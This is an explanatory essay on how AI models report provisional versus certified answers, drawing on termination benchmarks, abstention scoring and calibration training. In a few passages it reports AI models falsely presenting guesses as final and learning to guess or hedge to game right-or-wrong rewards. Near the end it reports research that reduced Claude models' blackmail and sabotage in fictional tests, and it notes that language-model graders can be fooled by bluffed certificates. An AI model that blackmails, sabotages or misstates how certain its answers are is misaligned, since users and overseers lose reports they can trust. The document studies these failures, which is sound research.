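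To send such corrections, the agent has to track which of its reports are still provisional. It can keep a list of them, recording when each was sent, who received it, what could overturn it and what the agent has done based on it. When a job finishes or a test fails, the agent checks the list. If it stops a job, it should note that the related answer will not be revised by further running, because nobody will see whether the job would have finished.

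### Hedging everything

If an AI adds "I can't be completely certain" to every answer, the user can't tell which answers might change. Suppose it reports that a script has finished, that an equation's root is 1.324718 to six decimal places and that another script will never finish. It has certified the first two answers but not the third, yet all three have the same caveat. The user may soon stop reading the caveats.

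Even a certified answer could be wrong because of a hardware fault or a bug in a proof checker. But this risk applies to almost everything a computer outputs, so mentioning it each time doesn't help anyone compare answers. The AI should mention it only if there is a particular reason for doubt, such as a known bug in the version of the checker it used.

A useful caveat identifies something that could overturn the answer, so the user knows what to watch for ("This would change if the script finished") or what to test next ("I tested only positive numbers"). If the AI can't name anything specific, it should recheck whether the answer is provisional. If it has a certificate, it should give the answer without a hedge.

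## Testing whether a model reports such answers honestly

Suppose a tester has to mark a model's reply that a program will never stop. If the tester runs the program for a week and it doesn't stop, the tester has no more proof than the model had. A test of honest reporting therefore needs questions whose answers the tester knows by some means other than running the program.

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team met this problem when it built HaltEval-prelim, a set of 230 small Python programs, half of which halt on every input. According to the team's report, *CWM* (2025), a model that answers that a program can run forever must name an input on which it does, and the tester runs the program on that input for five seconds. The model earns the point only if the program times out and also has the label "non-terminating", which comes from the collections of C programs that the team translated into Python.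 The team gives the example of a program that runs for 7.5 million years on the input 42 and then stops. A model that claims this program runs forever gets no point, even though the test run times out. A tester who used the timeout itself as the label would mark the program as endless and penalise every model that analysed it correctly.

The five-second run misses some wrong answers. If a program runs forever on the input 7 but halts after ten seconds on 42, a model that wrongly names 42 still gets the point. The team accepts that its scores may be too high for this reason.

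Many labels of this kind come from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software that checks other software. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), anyone can contribute programs, and participants can challenge expected answers they think are wrong. The competing tools also produce evidence for their verdicts, and other tools check that evidence. Most of it has no independent answer key, so SV-COMP has the checkers vote. The vote counts if at least two checkers reach a verdict and at least 75% of them agree.

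*Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization* (2026) gives an example, derived from a real bug, of a program with three nested loops that can run forever. Two tools proved that it can, and three reached no verdict. PROTON, which won the termination category in 2025 and 2026, wrongly reported that the program halts.

### Where a tester can get reliable answers

A tester can choose the answer first and then write a program to fit it. Suppose a program starts at 1, keeps adding 3 and stops if it reaches exactly N. If N is 3,000,000,000,000,001, it stops after a quadrillion additions, but if the last digit is changed to 2, it never stops. The two programs differ in one character, and running both for a day won't show which one stops.

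The tester has to specify whether the program's integers have a maximum size, though. If N is 101, the program never stops with unlimited whole numbers, but with 32-bit unsigned integers, which return to 0 after 4,294,967,295, it reaches 101 after about 2.9 billion additions.

Testers can also use questions that someone has since settled by proof. For example, computer-checked proofs show whether each of millions of 5-state Busy Beaver machines halts. A model may have learned the famous results in training, so the tester should pick obscure machines. Settled questions are also easier on average than open ones, so a model that does well on them may do worse on open questions.

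Both sources mostly test whether a model can find a proof. To test what a model reports when it has no proof, the tester can write a process, hide its code, and reveal only its outputs, one at a time. Having written the process, the tester knows its limit. The tester can also wait to choose the limit, repeating the same output until the model calls it final and then changing it. This fairly tests whether the model wrongly calls an output final, since nothing it had seen ruled out a later change. The method would be unfair for testing probability estimates, because a forecast of "90% likely to stay the same" would fail every time.

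Each test item needs two labels, one for the true answer and one for the strongest report that the model's evidence supports. If a model has only watched a program run and replies "it never stops", it wrongly presents its answer as final, even if the program never stops. A test that records only the true answer would count this reply as a success.

### Five models and 2,328 C programs

The largest test of language models on this kind of question is by Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*. They used 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, about two thirds of which halt on every input. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Meta's CWM, all from 2025. Each could answer that the program terminates on every input, that it doesn't, or "unknown". The points follow the competition's rules:

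| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Terminates" | +2 | −32 |
| "Does not terminate", with a valid witness | +1 | – |
| "Does not terminate", without a valid witness | 0 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A *witness* here is a graph of program states that contains a cycle and shows how a run can go on forever. The verification tool UAutomizer checks whether the program can follow this graph. If the program can, the witness certifies the answer "does not terminate".

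GPT-5 did best, with F1 scores of 0.98 for terminating programs and 0.97 for non-terminating ones. F1 is high only if most of the model's verdicts of one kind are right and it also finds most of the programs of that kind. However, GPT-5 gave a valid witness for only 41.4% of its correct "does not terminate" verdicts, and it answered "unknown" in only 0.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid witness for 40.7% of its correct "does not terminate" verdicts and answered "unknown" in 0.3% of cases.

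GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so formatting doesn't explain the invalid witnesses. The programs were often long, averaging about 4,900 tokens when GPT-5's witness was valid and about 10,400 when it failed. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid graph in 80% of attempts. It succeeded in 87% when asked instead for the exact condition under which the program runs forever, such as "x is even". The 41.4% may also be a little low, because the study used one checker, whereas SV-COMP accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it.

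A correct verdict without a valid witness may still rest on good reasoning, but the user has nothing to check. The models in the study had to supply a witness or answer "unknown" and couldn't mark such a verdict as provisional, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 could tell its valid witnesses from its invalid ones.

By contrast, a model did not have to give evidence to earn two points for a correct "terminates", so a hunch scored as much as a proof. The competition itself, SV-COMP, checked certificates of termination only on a trial basis in 2026, but it has announced that this checking will be mandatory from 2027.

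### How sure a model should be before it answers

The points determine how confident a model has to be for an answer to be worth giving. Suppose it thinks a program terminates with probability p. Answering "terminates" then earns on average

2p − 32(1 − p),

which is more than the 0 for "unknown" only if p is above 32/34, or about 94.1%. A model that is 90% sure would lose 1.4 points on average by answering.

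For "does not terminate", let q be the probability that this is right and w the chance that a right verdict earns a valid witness. The average is

wq − 16(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 16/(16 + w). With GPT-5's w of 0.414, the threshold is about 97.5%. If every correct verdict earned a valid witness, it would be 94.1%. If the model can check its witness before answering and the check succeeds, the calculation is unnecessary, because the verdict is then certain.

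Ravikumar gives the general rule, which goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If a right answer earns C, a wrong one W and an abstention A, answering pays when confidence is above

(A − W)/(C − W).

Many well-known benchmarks give 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. The threshold is then 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. To show how much this affects rankings, Ravikumar re-scored published results for eight older models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o ranked second by share of correct answers. When each wrong answer lost a point, it fell to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had answered only a quarter of the questions. Since no single penalty suits every use, Ravikumar recommends publishing the ranking for a range of thresholds.

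Sultan and colleagues told the models that a wrong "terminates" would carry the largest penalty and "unknown" would carry none, but didn't give the point values. The models therefore couldn't have worked out the 94% threshold. A test of whether a model adjusts its answers to the scoring should state the point values and vary them. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) does something similar on ordinary questions, with a sentence in the prompt that reflects a reward for abstaining of between 0.2 and 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that would earn 0.8 for abstaining should answer only when its confidence is above 80%.

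### Ten answers that have to agree

Sultan and colleagues also tried to make the models more cautious. They generated 20 answers per program, drew ten at random and accepted a verdict only if all ten agreed. They counted any disagreement as "unknown".

| Model | Score with one answer | Score with ten | "Unknown" with one answer | "Unknown" with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
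| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

The highest possible score was 4,079, and PROTON, the winning tool, had 3,685.

Qwen3-32B's score rose so much because one wrong "terminates" loses as many points as sixteen right ones earn. When the model's ten answers disagreed, the rule replaced a risky verdict with "unknown", which loses no points. But its F1 scores fell from 0.90 to 0.83 for terminating programs and from 0.78 to 0.59 for the others, because F1 counts "unknown" as a mistake.

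The total is also sensitive to a few programs. It weights four categories equally, although the smallest contains 34 programs and the largest 1,820. One wrong answer of "terminates" lowers the total by about 548 points in the smallest category and by about 10 in the largest. Qwen3-32B's gain of 2,670 points could come from five avoided errors in the smallest category or from more than 250 in the largest.

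Agreement among repeated answers is the same kind of evidence as an answer that has stopped changing, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a model answers a question about a program ten times, and each answer independently has a 30% chance of being wrong. All ten will be wrong only about 6 times in a million. But if something in the program misleads the model 95% of the time, all ten will be wrong in about 60% of cases. The vote also ignores "unknown" answers, so one "terminates" and nine "unknowns" count as unanimous. An AI that uses such a vote should report "all ten of my attempts gave this answer" and, if it has been measured on similar programs, how often its unanimous answers were right.

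GPT-5's ten answers disagreed on about 3% of the programs, but it answered "unknown" only 0.5% of the time, so on some programs it must have given a definite answer that another attempt would have contradicted.

### Results from later in 2026

In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in May on 500 SV-COMP tasks, including 50 programs that terminate and 50 that don't. The models answered without extended reasoning and had no "unknown" option. Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 98.5% of the terminating programs and 89% of the non-terminating ones. It was right about 70% of the non-terminating programs with 101 to 400 lines, though there were few programs of that length.

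Given 1,000 programs that terminate and 1,000 that don't, a model with Claude Opus 4.7's overall error rates would answer "terminates" for about 985 of the first group and 110 of the second. That answer would be right about 90% of the time, below the 94.1% needed to break even, so "unknown" would have scored better. If two thirds of the programs terminate, as in SV-COMP 2025, the figure rises to between 94% and 95%, and "terminates" barely outscores "unknown". How far a user can trust the model's "terminates" therefore depends on where the programs come from.

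Other models had different biases. Mistral Large 3 correctly classified every program that terminates but only 47.5% of those that don't. GPT-OSS 120B correctly classified every non-terminating program but only 76.5% of the terminating ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so testers should report an error rate for each kind of program.

Bayer and colleagues also used a model to classify 1,069 cases, across all types of task, in which a tested model had failed to report a fault. In 27% of them, the tested model found the fault and then explained it away. In one example, a program picks a 32-bit unsigned integer x and subtracts 2 until x is 0. If x is odd, it wraps around from 1 to 4,294,967,295 and never reaches 0. Mistral Large 3 noticed the jump but concluded that x must reach 0. Another 8% of the failures, mostly on termination tasks, came from confusing "for some input"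 with "for every input".

A test can avoid much of the labelling problem by also asking for a certificate of termination, usually a *ranking function*, which is a quantity that falls with every round of a loop and can't fall forever. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RAINFALL, in which a language model proposes ranking functions and a separate verifier checks them. If no proposal passes within the budget, the system returns "Unknown".

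One example is a loop that runs while x is above 0, subtracting y from x and then adding 1 to y. If y starts out negative, x grows at first, so x alone can't serve as a ranking function. But y rises in every round, and once y is positive, x falls in every round too (assuming the numbers don't overflow). The proof therefore uses −y until y is positive and x after that. When a proposal fails, the verifier returns a counterexample where it can, and the model tries again. RAINFALL also checks that the model hasn't altered the program to make the proof easier.

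With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than PROTON. It returned "Unknown" for the other 25, which is the honest answer when no proof has been accepted. On a subset of 170 programs, it proved termination for 163 with GPT-5.5 and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7. RAINFALL claims termination only after the verifier has accepted a proof. All 358 programs terminate, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would have wrongly claimed termination on their own.

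### What abstention and calibration benchmarks cover

Most abstention benchmarks use questions that nobody could answer as worded. *AbstentionBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets that cover false premises, missing context, unknown facts and altered maths problems. It also includes answerable questions so that a model can't do well by always abstaining. SelfAware, as *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes it, has 1,032 unanswerable questions on topics such as the future, personal taste and unsettled science. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses questions about concepts that don't exist. None of them has a category for halting or for answers that are reachable only in the limit.

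AbstentionBench found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, although Ravikumar points out that this average comes from only two pairs of models.

These benchmarks also give each question a fixed label, such as "unanswerable". *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticises this because the label is the same for every model, and asks instead why a particular model can't answer. For limit questions, the right report also depends on the evidence so far, even when the question and the model stay the same. After a thousand steps, the right report on a program may be "it hasn't stopped so far", and after a million it may be "it stopped at step 814,302".

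The marking would have to change too. The AbstentionBench instructions reprinted in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) allow the judging model only two verdicts, "yes, this is an abstention" or "no". The reply "It hasn't stopped in a million steps, and I expect that it never will" contains a certified fact and a conjecture, and either verdict would lose the difference between them. *Know2Guess* (2026) distinguishes attempted answers, abstentions for lack of knowledge, refusals on policy grounds and replies that the software couldn't read, but it has no category for a provisional answer either.

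Testing calibration requires known outcomes. A tester can get these for next-day forecasts by waiting, but needs programs with known answers to check every forecast of whether a program will ever stop.

The termination benchmarks come closest to testing models on limit questions, since some of them allow "unknown" as an answer and require certificates. But a model answers each question only once, and the benchmarks don't test whether it states correct bounds, updates its report as the budget grows or corrects a report that turns out to be false.

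### Six things to measure

A fuller test could use the following measures:

| Measure | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| False claims of finality | Questions that the available evidence leaves open | The model calls its answer final but has no valid certificate |
| Needless hedging | Questions with a finished run or a short proof | The model hedges or abstains |
| Correctness of bounds | Quantities that the model can only bound | The bound is false, or weaker than the evidence allows |
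| Wording as the budget grows | The same question after a thousand, a million and a billion steps | The model's certainty changes without a new certificate, or fails to change when there is one |
| Consistency under rephrasing | The same question in different words | Two answers that the model calls final contradict each other |
| Quality of retractions | An event that overturns an earlier report | The model leaves out the old answer, the new one or the reason |

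The tester should report the rates of both false claims of finality and needless hedging, because a model can reduce the first to zero by calling every answer provisional and the second by calling every answer final. If the model states the status of each answer in a separate field, as in the report format described earlier, software can do most of the marking. The tester should also try ordinary conversation, because a model may fill in the field correctly and then tell the user "it never stops" as if that answer were final.

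False claims of finality are serious enough to require a large test. A model that makes such claims 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 independent questions without making one.

A tester who doesn't know the exact answer can still check some bounds. Suppose the tester writes a 300-character program that prints a file, then asks the model for the length of the shortest program that prints it. If the model replies "at most 280 characters" and supplies a program, the tester can run it. If the model replies "at least 350", the 300-character program proves it wrong. But if the model replies "exactly 280", the tester may be unable to check whether a shorter program exists, and should ask for a proof.

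The budget test checks whether a model treats a long run as proof that a program never stops. The model might report "it hasn't stopped yet" after a thousand steps, "it probably never stops" after a million and "it never stops" after a billion. The second report may be reasonable if the model can say what the probability is based on. The third wrongly presents the answer as final, because the model still has no certificate. In some trials the program should then stop, to check that the model gives a plain "yes" without the earlier caveats.

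Rephrasing a question can expose errors even when the tester doesn't know the answer. If a model answers "yes" to both "Will this program stop?" and "Will this program run forever?" and calls both answers final, at least one of them is false. A model can answer one wording correctly and say "I don't know" to another without contradicting itself, and the Consistent Reasoning Paradox shows that a model that never errs can't always avoid this. Consistent answers can still be wrong. In a check on HaltEval-prelim, Sultan and colleagues found that renaming functions and variables didn't lower the models' performance, but they left more thorough rewriting of the programs to future work.

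To test retractions, the tester can let the model report on a running process and then change the process's output. If the model labelled its earlier answer as current, it only needs to send an update, but if it called the answer final, it should issue a correction. In some trials, the user should ask "Are you sure?" without giving any new evidence. A model with a valid certificate should then keep its answer and show the certificate again.

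## Training a model to report such answers honestly

Suppose ten programs were started, three have halted so far, and a model in training has to say how many will ever halt. Its best guess is five, which it thinks has a 30% chance of being right. If the right number earns 1 point and every other reply earns 0, guessing five earns 0.3 points on average. "I don't know" and "at least three" both earn nothing, even though the three halted programs prove that "at least three" is true.

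### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Some answer always has a chance of being right, and even a 1% chance gives a higher expected score than abstaining.

Reinforcement learning makes replies that earn more than average more likely. If a model guesses on 100 questions like the one about the ten programs, about 30 guesses earn a point and the other 70 earn the same as abstaining. Training therefore makes guessing more common until the model stops abstaining.

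The guesses come from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues expect that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know a birthday, but right-or-wrong rewards encourage it to guess.

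The habit can also spread to tasks outside the training set. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on school maths problems, none of which involved tools, made models more likely to call software tools they didn't have.

Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. If an error loses 1 point, the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested whether telling already trained models the scoring rules is enough to make them abstain when they should. They stated the rules with each factual question to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the penalty was larger, but not often enough. When an error lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below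 zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The same study shows why a developer might hesitate to train a model to abstain. When the models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed, they made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, which would make it look worse in any ranking by accuracy.

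### Rewards for abstention and for stated probabilities

Ravikumar lists several projects since 2025 that train models with three rewards, for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An abstention reward of 0.5 is enough to make the 30% guess worse than abstaining. But this scheme gives the same reward to every response short of an answer, so a model that could report "at least three" gains nothing by doing so instead of abstaining.

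A reward for stated probabilities keeps more of what the model knows. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a probability q that it is right. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have long used. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

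p² − (q − p)².

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its real confidence, p. The average is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30%, and −0.27 if it states 90%.

Some scoring rules that reward honest probabilities would fail here. With a logarithmic score in place of the squared term, the honest 30% guess would earn about −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers on hard questions.

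Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one, both or neither, so the model often had too little evidence. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence.

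| Reward in training | Right answers, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Right answers, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and stated probability | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was 63% accurate and had a calibration error of 37%, exactly the error it would have if it claimed 100% confidence every time. This match also holds on the other tests. Adding the probability term removed nearly all of this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

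Calibration doesn't always carry over even that well. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a similar model only for its stated uncertainty on trivia questions. The calibration error fell from 42 to 16 percentage points on trivia, but on school maths problems it was 32 before training and 33 after. The model did get better at giving its right maths answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) proposes using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

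In these experiments, every question has a known answer and the model replies once. Training this way can teach a model how sure to sound, but gives it no practice in admitting that an earlier reply was wrong.

### What limit questions add

The usual way to label training examples fails when the question is whether a program halts. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 programs for a million steps each and sees 600 halt. Of the other 400, 100 would halt later and 300 would never halt.

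If the developer keeps only the finished runs, every label is "halts". A model that always answers "it halts" then gets a perfect training score, although it is wrong about 300 of the original programs. If the developer instead labels the 400 unfinished runs "never halts", 100 of those labels are false. A calibration test with the same labels won't reveal the problem, because it treats the false labels as correct.

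One remedy is to ask whether each program halts within a million steps, since the runs provide a correct label for all 1,000 programs.

A developer can use proofs to correctly label some programs as never halting, but these are mostly programs that are easy to analyse. The model may then learn to predict that short loops run forever and long programs halt, a pattern that comes from the developer's proof methods. Training on pairs of nearly identical programs, only one of which halts, makes this shortcut useless.

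Rewarding a model only when a run settles the question also biases it toward "it will halt." Suppose a prediction earns 1 point when a run confirms it and loses 1 when a run refutes it. The only event that can settle the question is the program halting, which adds a point for "it will halt" and subtracts one for "it will never halt." So "it will halt" is the safer answer for every program, including those that almost certainly run forever. Treating a timeout as confirmation that a program never halts reverses the bias, because it rewards "it will never halt" on every slow program.

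A forecast with a deadline avoids both problems, and training doesn't have to wait for the deadline. The developer can record month-long runs in advance, show the model only the first hour of each, and immediately score its forecast for the rest of the month.

Rewarding consistency is a further risk. A developer might penalise changes of answer to stop a model from giving in whenever a user asks "Are you sure?" In the earlier question of whether an odd number of five programs will halt, suppose a right final answer earns 1 point and each change of answer loses 0.3 points. If all five programs halt one after another, a model that reports every change scores 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5 points. A model that repeats "even" to the end is wrong and scores 0. Training would therefore favour the model that ignores the evidence. The penalty should apply only to changes that no new evidence supports.

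### Detecting false statements from examples

A developer might hope to avoid some of this labelling by training a detector of the model's false statements on true statements alone. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied when this can work. In their setting, the true statements form an unknown language from a known list of candidates. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model can produce a given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement, and it succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right answer.

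They prove that such a detector exists if and only if some learner can identify the right language in the limit from the same examples. One direction is simple to prove. If a learner eventually identifies the language, the detector can look for model outputs outside the learner's current guess, checking more and more statements over time.

Conversely, if a detector exists, a learner can run it on each candidate language as if that language were the model's output, and guess the first candidate that contains every example so far and that the detector clears. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that omits a true statement. They never rule out a candidate that contains all the true statements and some false ones, but the detector eventually flags it.

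Detection is impossible whenever identification is impossible, as with the list of languages behind Gold's theorem, which contains every finite language and one infinite one. Detection is possible for other lists, such as the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The smallest number seen so far eventually identifies the language, so a detector exists by Karbasi and colleagues' own theorem, although they mistakenly give this list as one with no detector.

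Labelled errors remove the obstacle. If the detector eventually receives every statement, correctly labelled "true" or "false", it can report "no false outputs" until it finds a statement labelled "false" that the model can produce. This works for every countable collection, meaning any whose members can be listed. Gold's informant supplies the same kind of labels and also lets a learner identify any language on such a list, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts.

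The verdict "no false outputs" is still never final, so an honest report would be "no false output among the 10,000 labelled errors checked so far". The proof also assumes that the set of possible outputs stays fixed, but each round of training changes it, so earlier checks may no longer apply.

The assumption of complete labels fails for halting because running a program will eventually expose a false claim that it never halts, but will never expose a false claim that it halts. If a model can make endlessly many claims that programs halt, checking whether all of them are true is like checking whether code halts on every input, which takes two limits. No detector can settle on the right verdict for every such model, however long it runs the programs. The missing labels have to come from proofs or from programs whose behaviour the developer chose.

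Karbasi and colleagues present their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. It supports including labelled errors, but they leave open how many a developer needs.

### Generating true statements with few errors or many

A learner can say only true things without identifying the whole truth. In *generation in the limit*, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, the learner receives true statements and has to produce new ones. It succeeds if it makes no errors after some point. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, even when the learner can't identify the right language. But the learner gets no signal that it has made its last error.

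In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) count a learner's errors instead of asking when the last one occurs. A learner can make few errors and still make its last one very late. Suppose two candidate languages share exactly a million statements. The learner can safely produce shared statements until they run out, and then it has to guess. It makes at most one error, but that error may come after a million steps.

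For a finite number of candidate languages, the method first gives each a weight of 1. At each step, the learner produces the unseen statement whose containing candidates have the largest total weight. When the next true example arrives, the method discards every candidate that doesn't contain the example, and doubles the weight of each remaining one that doesn't contain the learner's statement. The total weight never rises, because the candidates containing the learner's statement had at least as much total weight as those containing the example. But every error doubles the weight of the right language. With 1,000 candidates, the total is at most 1,000, and ten doublings would give 1,024, so the learner makes at most nine errors.

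For an infinite list, the number of errors can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the right language's position on the list. But a method with the best earlier guarantees on when the last error occurs must make a number of errors proportional to that position. All these bounds require the right language to be on the list. The basic versions also require every example to be true, though the paper extends them to noisy examples.

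A model with such a guarantee could report that at most nine of its statements will ever be false. It couldn't identify which ones, so the guarantee does not make any single statement final.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow infinitely many errors but limit their rate. For example, a learner that errs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never stops making errors, but their share of all steps tends to 0. They prove that allowing such errors makes more collections learnable, and that each higher permitted rate adds still more. All of these added collections are uncountable, because countable ones are learnable without the extra errors. If each language in a collection can be listed by some program, the collection is countable, so allowing these errors matters little when choosing between computable descriptions of the truth. The proofs also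 assume learners with unlimited computing power.

Errors can still be useful for a countable collection of languages if the examples never reveal part of the correct one. In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) measure a learner's coverage, which is how much of the correct language it eventually produces. If the examples reveal only a small share of that language, the best known guarantee for a learner that eventually stops making errors is coverage of half that share. Their learner instead mixes safe outputs with exploratory ones that are sometimes false. The share of false outputs tends to 0, and when the examples reveal almost nothing, coverage approaches 100%. If the examples eventually reveal the whole language, their bounds show no such benefit.

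Running programs similarly leaves out part of the truth, since it can never show that a program runs forever. A model that claims without proof that certain programs run forever will be right about some and wrong about others. The theorem doesn't identify which claims are false, so the model should report every such claim as provisional.

### A training recipe

The following recipe combines methods that researchers have tried with proposals that go beyond the experiments above.

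1. *Generate processes with known limits.* As for a test, the developer chooses the answers first and writes programs to fit them, including nearly identical pairs with different answers and quantities that a model can only bound. (Proposal.)
2. *Vary the budget.* The model sees the same process at several stages, and the right report depends on the stage. (Damani and colleagues tried a relative of this when they removed paragraphs from questions. Using it on running processes is a proposal.)
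3. *Reward the claimed status as well as the answer.* A model that calls an answer certified has to supply a certificate. (Researchers have tried rewards for stated probabilities. Rewards for the status are a proposal.)
4. *Let later evidence overturn some reports.* The model then has to issue a proper retraction. If a user merely asks "Are you sure?", it should keep its answer. (Proposal.)
5. *Hold out whole types of problem.* A model might train on halting and on counting halted programs, and then face infinite streams or shortest programs in the test. (Tried for calibration, by testing on unfamiliar kinds of questions.)

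For the third step, the rewards could look like this, where q is the model's stated probability that the answer will change by a deadline, and c is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't:

| Report | Reward |
|---|---|
| Certified, and a checking program accepts the certificate | 1 |
| Certified, but the certificate is missing or fails | −1 |
| Provisional, with a forecast q | ½ − ½(q − c)² |

Suppose a model knows it is watching a program run but can't see the code. After 1,000 steps without a halt, it reports "it hasn't halted so far; provisional; 20% chance that it halts within the next million steps". The forecast earns 0.18 points if the program halts in that time and 0.48 if it doesn't. If the model had instead reported "it never halts" as certified, it would have lost a point either way. Once the program halts, the model can report "it halts" as certified, with the finished run as the certificate,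 and earn the full point.

Needless hedging also loses points, because a provisional report earns at most 0.5, while a valid certificate earns 1. A provisional report with an honest forecast earns at least 0.375 on average, so submitting a doubtful certificate improves the expected score only if its chance of passing is above roughly 70%. The developer can raise that threshold with a larger penalty.

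If a fifth of the training programs halt after the cut-off, the model can learn to forecast "20%" every time, and the figure will be wrong for a user's programs. The developer should vary this share and give the model a record to base its forecasts on, such as "12 of 400 earlier jobs finished within a day".

A program should check the certificates wherever possible. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders may sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. Training with such a grader would reward a model for finding certificates that only look valid.

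### Weak generalisation and stock phrases

A model may learn to report answers to halting questions well and still tell a user that a bug is gone because nobody has seen it for three weeks. Anthropic met a similar problem when it tried to stop Claude models from resorting to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). It first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in situations closely resembling the test, but this reduced the model's rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

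Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%. A much larger set of these examples, totalling 85 million tokens (word fragments), lowered it to about 1%. Three million tokens of a quite different kind of text, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than the models trained on examples that closely resembled the test.

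The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. Without that revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to those in the test can hide a problem, because the test score improves while behaviour elsewhere does not. The same could happen when training a model not to claim falsely that an answer is final, which is a reason to exclude the held-out problem types from training entirely.

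Their results also suggest teaching the model the reasons for a good report. In one training conversation, a user might ask whether three weeks without a crash is enough to tell a client that a bug is fixed. The model would explain why three weeks without a crash can't prove this and suggest writing "no crash since the update of 3 May". This proposal is by analogy, because Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct, not the reporting of uncertainty. They also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

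A cruder failure is that the model learns the wording of an honest report without the judgement behind it. Suppose a grader gives one point for the right answer and a bonus for any expression of uncertainty. "I can't be certain, but it never halts" then gets both whenever the guess is right. Since hedging never lowers the score, the model will soon hedge in every report, including those on programs that have already halted.

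The status rewards above depend on the certificate and the forecast, so they don't reward the phrase "I can't be certain" itself. The developer should still check ordinary conversations, which have no status field. A simple check is to show the model the same program shortly before and shortly after it halts. If the phrase appears in 90% of the replies before and 85% of the replies after, the user learns almost nothing from it about whether the program has halted.
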